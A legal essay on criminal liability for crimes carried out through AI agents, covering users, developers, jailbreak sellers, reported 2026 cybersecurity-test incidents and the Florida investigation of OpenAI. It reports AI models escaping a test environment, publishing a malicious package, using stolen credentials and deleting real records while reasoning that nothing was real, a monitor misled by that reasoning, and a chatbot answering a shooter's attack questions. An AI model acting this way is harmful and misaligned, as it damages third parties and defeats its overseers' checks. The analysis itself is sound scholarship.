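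*Jogee* is about two people, but the hospital user is better seen as one person using a sophisticated tool. This makes his position worse, because the only mental element required of a direct perpetrator is that of the offence itself, which for damage to computers is often recklessness. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a person who knowingly does an unauthorised act to a computer, or causes one to be done, and is reckless about impairing its operation. Section 3ZA, a more serious offence that can carry a life sentence, covers reckless as well as intended damage to human welfare. Prosecutors would have to prove that he was aware of the risk to the ward's systems, but not that he wanted them shut down.

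The court would look first at the user's state of mind when he gave the instruction. If he then went to bed, nothing the agent did overnight could change what he had known that evening. But he might become liable for failing to act on what he learned when he woke. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then did nothing about it. A user who reads in the morning that the ward is offline and leaves the agent running is in much the same position.

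Some departures from the plan don't affect the user's liability. An accessory to burglary needn't know the date or the address, and a user who expected his agent to get in through the email server has no defence if it used the pharmacy's computer instead. He also has no defence if the agent mistakes another hospital for the one he named, because the English offence of unauthorised access doesn't require him to have had a particular computer in mind. There is more room for argument when both parties are human. Simester and Stark think that someone who clearly encourages the killing of one person should not answer for his partner's decision to kill somebody else, though he may answer for a shot that misses and hits a bystander. An AI agent's mistaken choice of hospital looks more like the missed shot than the decision to kill somebody else.

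### If a patient dies

A death on the ward would raise the question of manslaughter, which in English law depends less on what the defendant had in mind. Under *Jogee*, someone who takes part in an unlawful act is guilty of manslaughter if death results and all sober and reasonable people would have recognised a risk of some harm to another person, even if not serious harm. The defence would point out that copying files isn't dangerous in itself. The prosecution would answer that a hospital's network also carries drug charts and alarms, so an intruder can injure people without meaning to. That answer is fairly strong for a hospital but would be weak if the files were a shop's customer list.

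The UK Supreme Court kept one exception, for an "overwhelming supervening act" by the perpetrator that nobody in the defendant's position could have contemplated. Simester and Stark would drop it and ask only whether the accessory intentionally helped with the crime actually committed. They also object that the Court of Appeal has since used foreseeable "escalation" to hold people liable for deaths that go beyond anything they meant to assist. Their argument concerns helpers, so it would not protect a user who is the perpetrator. That user could still argue that the AI agent's behaviour was too freakish to count as his doing, but not that another person freely chose to kill.

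Some offences require no fault for the additional harm. Abbott and Sarch imagine hackers who use an AI system to drain a fund and unforeseeably bring down an electricity grid. If people die, the American felony murder rule might apply. Under that rule, a burglar can be guilty of murder if he startles a homeowner who then has a fatal heart attack. The rule wouldn't cover damage to property, so they suggest a new offence, "Causing Harm Through Criminal Uses of AI", which would require no fault for the further harm. Under one theory they cite, such offences are justified where the original crime typically carries a risk of the same general kind of harm. Breaking into a hospital's systems meets that condition more easily than stealing money does.

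Federal law already has a similar rule for computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and thereby causes damage and loss, even if he did not foresee the damage. Robert Morris, a student, was convicted under an older version of the Act after his program spread across the early internet. It copied itself much faster than he had planned and crashed machines he had not meant to harm. The appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access but did not have to prove he intended the damage.

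### When the user wanted no crime

All of these routes to liability start from a user who meant to commit some crime. Krook describes a user with no such intent, who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to register the company and run the meetings. If the user neither intended nor foresaw anything of the kind, he committed no initial crime that could make him liable for the scheme.

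This is one of five scenarios in which Krook asks whether each of four parties would be criminally liable. The answers, slightly condensed, are these:

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits a crime nobody asked for | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| User sets out to commit a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
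| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users instruct one agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Agents instruct other agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Of the 20 combinations, Krook counts one in which someone is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. The table has eight entries that read "depends" or "possibly" and eight that are a plain no. These match the totals if the two "unlikely" entries count as uncertain and the "very unlikely" entry counts as a no.

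The tally summarises one author's legal judgements and does not measure how often crimes go unpunished. Five of the nine failures are for the AI agent, which can never be a defendant. The scenario with the criminal user also adds a failure, even though the guilty person in it is liable. When nobody can identify the user, there may well be a guilty person whom the police can't find, but that is a problem of detection, not a gap in criminal law. Counting whole scenarios would be more informative than counting boxes, because it would single out the misaligned agent as the case in which everyone involved may be innocent.

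Krook imagines a user who jailbreaks an AI agent to plan a terrorist attack. The AI agent pays different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a sporting event will be held and get tickets. Each errand is legal, and someone who knows about only one of them is an innocent agent. An accessory must know the essential facts that make the plan a crime. Simester and Stark, citing a 1978 House of Lords case, explain that she need not know exactly which crime is planned if she contemplates several and the one committed is among them. Deliberately not asking questions may count as knowledge.

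If the user planned the attack, he is guilty through the innocent people the agent hired, whether or not he knew it had hired them. If the agent devised the crime without him, nobody can be convicted, because the people it hired are innocent. Krook expects the police to be tempted to blame the hired person in such cases just because they can find her. The courier in the hospital example should not be held guilty just because nobody else can be convicted.

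### The testing incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case in which no human wanted the crime. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and changed its explanation of the first three.

Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model attacks a target machine to retrieve secret information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration in an environment built by an outside partner. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that ordinary users encounter, as is normal in such tests, and the instructions did not say which systems were off limits.

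Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It looked for ways to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address, and eventually found a free email service. It then published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database. The model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation throughout its written reasoning.

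Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but believed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third model, used only for internal research, checked its surroundings at length and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it later realised that the internet was real, but in most reruns from points in the same transcript, it continued attacking.

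The people running these tests asked for an attack only on a simulated target. Under the Computer Misuse Act the defendant must know that the access is unauthorised, and they thought there was no outside system to access. Carelessness about the network settings does not amount to that knowledge. They may have been negligent, which matters for a civil claim, but on these facts no human seems to have committed a computer crime. The hospital user differs from them because he knows that he has no permission.

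The models can seem like innocent agents, similar to a human tester who has been lied to. Opus 4.7 resembles someone who mistakenly believes they have permission, because it went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised.

Mythos 5 is a worse match. Anthropic reran parts of its transcript with stronger signs that the environment was real, and the model kept attacking, though it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results without the preceding transcript were much more likely to recognise a real system. Several times, when the model came across signs that the environment was real, it remarked that its planned step would work on the real internet as well as in a simulation. A human who reasoned like that would look reckless or wilfully blind.

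That comparison doesn't settle anyone's liability. Innocent agency requires a guilty person behind the act, and these tests had none. If a criminal had deliberately told Mythos 5 that a real hospital was a simulation, he would be guilty no matter how badly the model had weighed the evidence. It is also unclear what the model believed. In July Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims based on what a model wrote about its own beliefs. It now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. A court that read an agent's logs for evidence of a state of mind could make the same mistake, and so could monitoring software. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos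 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

The incidents matter more because they make this kind of harm easier to foresee. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack, but the hospital user is telling it to do that. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A user who knew of such results would find it hard to deny that he was aware his agent might damage something else on the network.

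Testers have also had notice of this risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. That decision is different from misconfiguring a network. Anyone who now connects a model without its usual safeguards or any limit on its targets will find it harder to call the result unforeseeable.

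### When the model refuses

In variant C of the hospital example, the agent refuses several times before a jailbreak works. Suppose instead that the jailbreak never works and the user gives up. Nobody has entered the hospital's network, but the user has tried to get medical records stolen.

If a user asked a human hacker to commit a crime and she refused, American prosecutors would usually charge the user with solicitation. Section 5.02 of the Model Penal Code defines this as asking or encouraging "another person" to commit a crime, with the purpose of bringing it about. An AI system is not a person, so asking it to commit a crime doesn't meet that definition. Conspiracy fails for the same reason, since it requires an agreement between people. English law doesn't recognise a conspiracy between an adult and a child under ten, so it is unlikely to recognise one between a user and software.

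Two users who agree to have an AI agent attack the hospital are conspirators before either has typed anything. Krook cites a 1985 English case in which friends agreed to shoot another friend in the leg if a court convicted him of burglary, hoping to get him a lighter sentence. They were guilty of conspiracy to pervert the course of justice, although the plan depended on a conviction that might never happen. Similarly, the two users would still be conspirators if the model refused.

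England replaced its old offence of incitement with sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007. Section 44 covers an act that is capable of encouraging or assisting an offence and is intended to do so. Under section 45 it is enough to believe that the offence will be committed and that the act will help. Section 46 covers someone who believes that one of several offences will follow but doesn't know which. The crime need not go ahead, so a hired driver who knowingly helps to prepare a robbery can be guilty even if the robbery never happens. Krook's suggestion that people who only assist, without encouraging, are immune if the user abandons the plan therefore reflects the law before the Act.

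These sections still don't suit a request to a machine. Section 44 doesn't contain the words "another person", but it concerns helping to commit an offence, and a model cannot commit one. A prosecutor could point to section 47, which in some cases lets the defendant's own guilty mind stand in for that of the person he encourages. That helps the prosecutor when the defendant tries to use an innocent human, but applying it to software would mean arguing about whether a program can do an "act" at all.

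A charge of attempt avoids the argument because it needs only one person. Under the Model Penal Code, the defendant must take a substantial step towards the crime, one that strongly corroborates his criminal purpose. Under section 5.01(2)(g), soliciting an innocent agent to do something that forms part of the crime can be enough. The section uses "agent" where the Code's main provision on innocent agency uses "person", which makes it slightly easier to apply to an AI system. The difference matters little, though, because the section's list of possible steps is not exhaustive. The hospital user who orders the break-in has done everything he planned to do himself, and the system's refusal is closer to a gun jamming than to a hired killer changing her mind.

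For an attempt, English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", which can be harder to prove. In *R v Geddes* (1996) the Court of Appeal quashed a man's conviction for attempted false imprisonment. He had been in a school lavatory block with a knife, rope and tape, but had not approached any pupil. Asking a chatbot which weaknesses are common in hospital networks is clearly preparation. So were the questions about explosives and ammunition that, according to Krook, a man asked ChatGPT before he set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Telling an AI agent to break into a named hospital's network, when it has the tools to do so, is much closer to the crime.

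In England, prosecutors may not need the law of attempt to convict the hospital user. The unauthorised access offence doesn't require the access to succeed, and the computer he causes to perform a function need not belong to the victim. His prompt made the developer's computers perform a function, even if they only produced a refusal, so on a literal reading he has committed the full offence. A court might hesitate to adopt that reading, since it would also catch someone who typed the request into a program that could only refuse. The American statute requires actual access, but it also punishes attempts.

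Giving up after the refusals would not help him much. English law has no defence of abandoning an attempt. The Model Penal Code has one, but only for a voluntary change of heart, and stopping because the agent refuses is not voluntary. The harder issue is whether he intended the crime. Novelists, safety researchers and bored teenagers all type criminal requests into AI systems, so a refused prompt may not be evidence of a plan. A real hospital's network address, a stolen password and six reworded requests in an hour would be much stronger evidence.

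## The developer as accomplice in criminal law

An AI model cannot commit a crime, so a developer whose model helps with one can only be an accessory to the user's crime. In the hospital example, the user commits an offence in all four variants, so there is a crime to which the developer could be an accessory. In Anthropic's testing incidents, no human seems to have committed a computer crime, so there would have been no such crime.

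Prosecutors have to prove that the developer helped the user and did so with the required state of mind. The help is usually easy to prove, because even slight help is legally enough and, in variants A, B and C, the developer's own computers carried out the attack.

It is harder to identify the human act that helped the user. Employees trained a model, offered it to the public and kept the service running before he typed anything, when they knew only that some of their customers would be criminals. None of them decided to help him in particular. If an employee later finds out what he is doing and leaves his account open, the defence will say that the company merely failed to stop him, which criminal law rarely punishes. Under the Model Penal Code, failing to prevent a crime makes someone an accomplice only if they had a legal duty to prevent it and wanted it to succeed. The prosecution will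 answer that the company was still supplying the service, which is an act. That seems right for a hosted model. In variant D, the only act the prosecution can point to is publishing the weights.

### Wanting the crime and knowing about it

American and English law differ on whether a helper has to want the crime to happen. Section 2.06(3) of the Model Penal Code covers a person who helps "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence. The American Law Institute rejected a draft that would also have covered people who knowingly gave substantial help.

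Federal courts also require intent, but they sometimes treat knowledge as enough to show it. Justus Rosemond took part in the sale of a pound of marijuana. The buyer ran off with the drugs, and someone on the sellers' side fired a gun. In *Rosemond v. United States*, Justice Elena Kagan (2014) wrote that prosecutors could convict him of aiding the gun offence if he actively took part in the deal knowing in advance that a confederate would carry or use a gun. The law firm Cahill (2014) explained in a memo on the decision that his intent had to cover the whole crime, although he needed to help with only one part of it.

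An AI developer is not an active participant in that sense. It is closer to a shopkeeper, and the court deliberately did not decide whether shopkeepers are guilty. Its example, in a footnote, is a gun dealer who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use the gun.

A California appeal court had considered a similar supplier in *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The charge was conspiracy, but the reasoning also applies to accomplices. Lauria's knowledge alone did not prove intent. A jury could infer intent if the supplier had a stake in the crime, if the service had no legitimate use, or if he did far more business with criminals than lawful demand could explain. The hospital user pays the same subscription as everyone else for an agent that most people use to write ordinary software, so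 a jury could not infer the developer's intent on any of these grounds. The court also suggested, however, that knowledge alone might be enough when the crime was serious.

In English law, an accessory must intend to help but need not want the offence to happen. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator at a colliery told a driver that his lorry was overloaded. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The operator had no interest in whether an overloaded lorry went on the road, but the court upheld the Coal Board's conviction as an accessory. Mr Justice Devlin said that a man who knowingly sells a gun for a murder can be guilty even if he cares only about the money. The court in *Jogee* kept this rule and mentioned an arms supplier as a possible example of such an accessory.

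However, the knowledge has to be fairly specific. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), a man bought cutting equipment that burglars used to break into a bank six weeks later. The court said that he had to know what type of crime they intended to be an accessory, and that suspecting some illegal purpose was not enough. In *Maxwell* (1978), a man guided a car full of terrorists to a pub in Northern Ireland without knowing whether they would use a bomb or guns. The House of Lords held that he was guilty because the bombing was one of the crimes he thought they might commit.

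Maxwell knew whom he was guiding, whereas a developer could accurately list the crimes its customers will commit without knowing which of them will commit those crimes. If it were enough to know that somebody would commit a crime of a familiar type, every manufacturer of kitchen knives would be an accessory to stabbings, and a court is very unlikely to go that far.

In the hospital example, the outcome therefore depends on what the employees who could close the account know while the attack is under way:

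| What they know or want | Model Penal Code | English accessory law |
|---|---|---|
| Some customers will break into networks | Not an accomplice | Almost certainly not an accessory |
| This customer may be attacking a hospital | Not an accomplice | Probably not, unless they deliberately avoid finding out |
| He is attacking it, and they keep serving him | Probably not, though a jury may infer purpose | Probably an accessory |
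| He is attacking it, and they want him to succeed | Accomplice | Accessory |

The two systems disagree mainly in the third row, where variant C is the most likely to fall. If monitoring software passes the record of the refusals to an employee who reads it and does nothing, that employee is in the same position under English law as the weighbridge operator.

Some legislatures have created lesser offences for people who know they are helping with a crime but do not act for that purpose. New York's offence of "criminal facilitation" applies to a person who believes it probable that he is helping someone who intends a crime, and whose help is actually used. In England, section 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, read literally, covers the release of almost any capable model, because the developer expects it to help with one crime or another. Section 50 gives a defence to people who acted reasonably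 in the circumstances they knew about. A developer with serious safeguards would rely on this defence, which would be much weaker for a developer with none.

German courts have developed a rule specifically for ordinary business services. If the supplier knows that the customer's only aim is to commit a crime, the service counts as criminal assistance. If the supplier only thinks a crime is possible, it usually doesn't, unless the risk he recognised was so high that he was in effect supporting someone plainly inclined to offend. This rule explains the hospital example better than either the American or the English rule, because it depends directly on how much the supplier knew about the particular customer.

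### Attributing knowledge to a company

So far, "the developer" has meant the developer's employees. To convict the company itself, prosecutors need a rule that attributes a person's state of mind to the company.

American federal law has a broad rule for holding companies guilty of their employees' crimes. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railroad's assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The Supreme Court held that a company is guilty of crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, as Just Security explains. An AI company could therefore be guilty if an account manager knowingly helped a criminal customer to keep that customer's subscription. The Model Penal Code is narrower. For most ordinary crimes, it holds a company guilty only if the board or a senior manager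 took part in the offence or recklessly tolerated it.

To convict a company, English courts traditionally looked for the guilty person among those who were its "directing mind and will", which in a large company means a few directors. A 2023 statute also made companies liable for listed economic crimes, such as fraud, by senior managers acting within their authority, and the Crime and Policing Bill introduced in 2025 proposed extending that to every offence. A night-shift employee who watches the hospital attack and leaves the account open might be an accessory in English law without making the company one. Companies can't be convicted under German law, though they can be fined for offences by their managers.

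Knowledge in a large company is also scattered. One team may know that a certain wording gets the agent to attack networks, while another knows that a customer keeps using that wording. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a US appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. Later courts have been reluctant to establish criminal intent by combining what was in different employees' minds.

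The model may have information that none of them has. In variant A, the agent's written reasoning might describe the request as illegal and the target as a hospital. If a human employee had written this, the federal rule, at least, would attribute the employee's knowledge to the company. A prosecutor could argue that the developer shouldn't escape liability by replacing the employee with software.

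Present law doesn't support the argument. The rules on attribution give a company the state of mind of a person, and an AI model is not a person. The text in the log is a record the company holds, like security camera footage that nobody has watched. Courts in Singapore faced a related question in *Quoine v B2C2*, a contract dispute over trades that a computer program had made at absurd prices. They considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same result, so the decision doesn't settle how to treat a system that works out its own plans. Just Security expects criminal liability through AI systems to become more likely as companies hand them more decisions. Such liability would require a new rule, however, because *New York Central* held a company liable for an employee who was himself guilty.

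The log still matters because someone may read it. If managers know that software flags attacks and make sure nobody looks at the alerts, a court may well treat this as wilful blindness. Leaving alerts unread only because there are too few reviewers is usually carelessness, which does not make anyone an accomplice.

### Backpage and FedEx

Two American prosecutions show how much evidence it takes to prove that a business intended to help its criminal customers. In 2018 the Justice Department seized Backpage, a classified advertising site it called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads, and announced charges against seven people. The main charges, under the Travel Act, required intent to promote or facilitate an illegal business, which is close to the intent required for aiding and abetting.

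Prosecutors had extensive evidence against Backpage. According to the indictment, its staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements, published the edited versions, and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's own moderation. The company capped the number of reports it sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children, and it sought Craigslist's share of the market when that competitor closed its adult section. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues. In 2023 a jury convicted three more defendants, though it convicted one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, on only one money laundering charge.

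In 2014 the US government charged FedEx with distributing drugs for online pharmacies that sold them based on a questionnaire, without a valid prescription. It alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had repeatedly warned FedEx, and that the company kept shipping even after it learned that pharmacy owners had been arrested and convicted. Its rival UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million. FedEx went to trial, and four days in, the government dropped the charges without explaining why. The judge had just asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies. No court decided the case, so it is not a precedent, but it shows what prosecutors thought they could prove.

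Just Security draws three factors from comparing Backpage with FedEx: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company shaped its business around the crime. Backpage staff edited individual advertisements and gave advice that only illegal advertisers needed. FedEx carried parcels for everyone on the same terms, and the pharmacies were a small part of its business.

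On the last two factors, the developer of a general-purpose model resembles FedEx. The comparison is weaker on detail, because FedEx moved a closed box, while the hospital user's agent chooses a method of attack to suit his target, writes the code and fixes it when it fails. That is far more individual help than FedEx gave. But the detail in Backpage mattered because people had supplied it, and their choices showed what they wanted. Nobody at the developer saw the agent's work, so its detail shows very little about what anyone there wanted. Detail would matter again if employees had tuned the model on break-ins that customers had found useful, or had written guides to getting past its refusals.

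The Justice Department has since indicated that it would be cautious about charging developers. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, told a cryptocurrency industry audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He said that developers who build neutral tools without criminal intent should generally not be responsible when other people misuse those tools. He added that a developer who contributes to an open-source project is not criminally liable without a specific intent to help with a crime. Galeotti was speaking about digital assets, but he also called the law "technology neutral", and Just Security reasonably reads the speech as a sign that federal charges against AI developers are unlikely without clear evidence of intent.

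The speech is a statement of policy that a later official can change, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors. About two weeks earlier, a federal jury in New York had convicted a developer of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Whether a tool is "neutral" is also a matter of judgement. A model trained to refuse some requests and accept others is not neutral in the way a spanner is, although the refusals are hardly evidence of ill intent by its developer.

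### People who sell jailbreaks

Someone who makes a living by defeating safeguards is in a far worse legal position than the company that built them. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a network it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. The following February it named four men, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that members of the network collected customers' login details that had been exposed online, used them to get into AI service accounts, and altered what the services would do. It alleges that they then resold the access with instructions for producing harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

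All three factors drawn from Backpage count against such a business. The instructions are detailed, they are useful mainly to people whom the safeguards would have stopped, and they are not a small part of a larger business. A court could infer purpose from this without a confession. Microsoft's action is civil, though, and the company said only that it was preparing to refer people to the police. Members of the network who used stolen logins would also have committed offences of their own, so prosecutors might never need to prove that they were accomplices to what their customers did.

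Suppose instead that the hospital user in variant C had bought his jailbreak from a stranger who sells prompts and has stolen nothing himself. If the stranger had written it for a hospital break-in, he would be an accomplice in either country. If he sold it to anyone who wanted it, he would point out that security researchers also buy jailbreaks, and an American prosecutor would have to show that he wanted the crimes to happen.

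English prosecutors have an easier route in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which punishes anyone who supplies an "article", including electronic data, believing that it is likely to be used in a computer misuse offence. Jailbreak prompts and model weights are both electronic data, so the section could apply to a developer who publishes an open-weight model with strong hacking capabilities as well as to someone who supplies a jailbreak. Under official guidance, prosecutors are to consider whether the article has widespread legitimate uses. This should protect most developers, but it would not protect a person who published a model with its refusals removed and advertised it to criminals.

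### The Florida State University shooting

Florida is conducting what appears to be the first criminal investigation of an AI developer over a user's crime. On April 17, 2025, a gunman at Florida State University in Tallahassee killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and wounded six other people. Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student. He pleaded not guilty to two counts of murder and seven of attempted murder (Payne, 2025). Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty.

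Ikner had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, almost every day. The Florida Phoenix reviewed logs released by the local prosecutor's office and counted more than 13,000 messages since March 2024, in an article republished by Orlando Weekly. Most were about homework, clothes, weight and girls, but some expressed suicidal thoughts. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports that he had asked repeatedly about the Oklahoma City bomber and, in March 2025, about earlier mass shootings.

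On the morning of the shooting at Florida State University, the user asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting there. He asked how many victims it usually takes to get media coverage, and ChatGPT told him that three or more deaths was often the unofficial bar. A minute later he asked about "3 plus at fsu", and it replied that this would almost certainly get national coverage. Over about two hours it also told him when the student union was busiest and how to fire a shotgun and a Glock handgun. At 11:54, about three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun, and it explained.

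At one point ChatGPT asked what he planned to use the gun for, but said it was asking so that it could recommend a suitable firearm or ammunition. It mentioned a suicide prevention line at least once during the year. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim* found no indication in the logs that it had confronted him about the suicidal thoughts, the campus or the guns. OpenAI says it identified his account after learning of the shooting in late April and gave the information to the police.

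James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on April 21, 2026. If ChatGPT were a person, he said, "it would be facing charges for murder". His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* cites the state's rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is a principal, as responsible as the person who carries it out. The office subpoenaed OpenAI for its policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes to the police, and for lists of its managers and the employees working on ChatGPT.

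OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters said ChatGPT gave factual answers with information widely available on the internet and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

### If ChatGPT were a person

Uthmeier's comparison is a good way to explain to the public why the logs are shocking. As a legal argument, it depends on several steps, most of which need more support than he has given.

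It takes for granted that a person who gave the same answers would be guilty. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill*, a criminal defence lawyer's article in the Daily Journal, agrees, arguing that Ikner had made his intentions clear and that the advice aided and encouraged him. But Florida's standard jury instruction requires a helper to have consciously intended that the crime be done, and in the reported messages Ikner never said that he was going to shoot anyone. A jury might well convict a friend who had sat beside him all morning, heard every question and then explained the safety catch. A librarian who answered one of the questions would not be liable. ChatGPT fits neither comparison exactly. Like the friend, it had the earlier questions available, but it was also answering an enormous number of other people and had no reason of its own to want anybody dead.

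The comparison also leads us to assume the missing element. When we imagine a person answering the questions, we imagine someone who connected them and understood what was coming. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone actually did. The transcripts alone can't show whether the system handled each question more or less as it came or recognised the danger and carried on. Even if they could, the law recognises no state of mind in software.

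Even if the imaginary person would be guilty, it doesn't follow that OpenAI is. If that person were an OpenAI employee, *New York Central* would apply and the company might be guilty of murder through its employee, but ChatGPT is not an employee. Uthmeier has accepted that it isn't a person and that his office is in "uncharted territory", as quoted in Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). He is right that charging companies with crimes is not new. But a company's guilt has to come from its people, and no report suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about these conversations before the shooting.

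That is why his investigation has moved on to the people. He told reporters that it would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". The last phrase describes negligence, which would not make anyone an accomplice. The first is the most useful to a prosecutor, and a different shooting shows what such knowledge could look like. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in British Columbia. Months earlier, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Michigan Public, OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account, and employees were alarmed enough to consider telling the police. The company banned the account but decided not to contact the police, and the user opened another account. The employees knew something specific about a particular user, but an accomplice charge would still be difficult, because the company had withdrawn its help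 from the account it knew about and not calling the police is an omission.

OpenAI's answer has weak points too. Someone who helps a criminal can be an accomplice even if the criminal could have found the same help elsewhere, and even if the helper didn't encourage the crime. The company's better argument is that none of its people intended the shooting or knew it was coming.

No report describes a jailbreak, a false story or a refusal that Ikner had to get around. In this respect the case is like variant A of the hospital example, although the hospital user announced his crime and Ikner, as far as anyone has reported, did not. A developer whose model has refused several times can point to the refusals as evidence that it didn't want the crime, and OpenAI can't do that here. But a prosecutor can't use the absence of a refusal as evidence that OpenAI did want the crime. It suggests that ChatGPT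 failed to connect a series of questions. That failure supports an argument about carelessness, and it is the main allegation in the civil suit that Chabba's family filed in May 2026.

### Recklessness as an alternative

If prosecutors can't prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to help, they might try to prove recklessness instead. The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) reports that law professors interviewed by the news agency AFP thought a prosecution realistic but complicated, and suggested charges based on recklessness or negligence. Asianet Newsable, drawing on the same interviews, reports that prosecutors would probably need internal documents showing that the company knew of the danger and did nothing. Florida's manslaughter statute covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", which the state's courts treat as close to recklessness.

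Such a charge would treat the company as having committed the killing itself, not as an accomplice, so prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company wanted the shooting. They would have to show that the company caused the deaths, and the gunman's own decision to fire is a serious obstacle to that. An accomplice charge requires proof of the helper's intention, but not proof that the crime would have failed without the help.

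The precedents are discouraging for prosecutors. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto, a car whose fuel tank the company allegedly knew was dangerous, but the jury acquitted Ford. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television programme. Both cases were easier to prosecute than Florida's because they didn't involve a third person who deliberately killed someone.

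Just Security contrasts them with *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which two large dogs killed a woman in the hallway of a San Francisco apartment building. Their owner had received repeated warnings, and there had been about 30 incidents in which the dogs threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. She kept walking them unmuzzled although she admitted she wasn't strong enough to hold them. California's Supreme Court held that a person can be guilty of murder if she is aware of endangering another's life and goes ahead anyway. In the guide's view, an AI developer would meet that standard only by ignoring similarly specific warnings of serious and imminent harm and refusing feasible safeguards that others widely use. An internal email about a general risk of violence would not be enough, but a file of near-identical conversations might be if managers had rejected a proposed fix because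 they would lose users.

### The proposed Florida law

By September 2026 Uthmeier had widened the investigation to the killing of two University of South Florida students, whose alleged killer had also used ChatGPT. He said he expected to issue more subpoenas and that investigators were examining what executives knew and intended (FOX 13, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). At the end of that month his office was still pursuing a separate civil suit against OpenAI, in which it had made a new request (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). It had not announced any criminal charge against the company.

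On September 8 he also proposed changing the law so that companies would face criminal penalties if an AI system they own, control or distribute takes part in a crime. The proposal also covers those with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists the penalties as heavy fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of business in the state.

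Uthmeier said that a chatbot can't be charged but that the corporation that designed and trained it can. Comparing the chatbot to a person doesn't explain why its words should count as the company's. If a statute treated them as the company's own, prosecutors would no longer need to show that an employee knew about the crime.

The law's reach would depend on the mental element it required. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) pointed out that his office has not specified one. The law would add little to what Florida can already do if prosecutors had to prove that executives wanted the crime. Without any mental element, a developer would be guilty whenever a user deceived its model, as in variant B, however good its safeguards were. The word "distribute" could also cover a developer that had published weights and lost all control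 over them, as in variant D. A recklessness requirement would be more defensible, because a jury could consider what the company knew about its safeguards and what it did about their failures.

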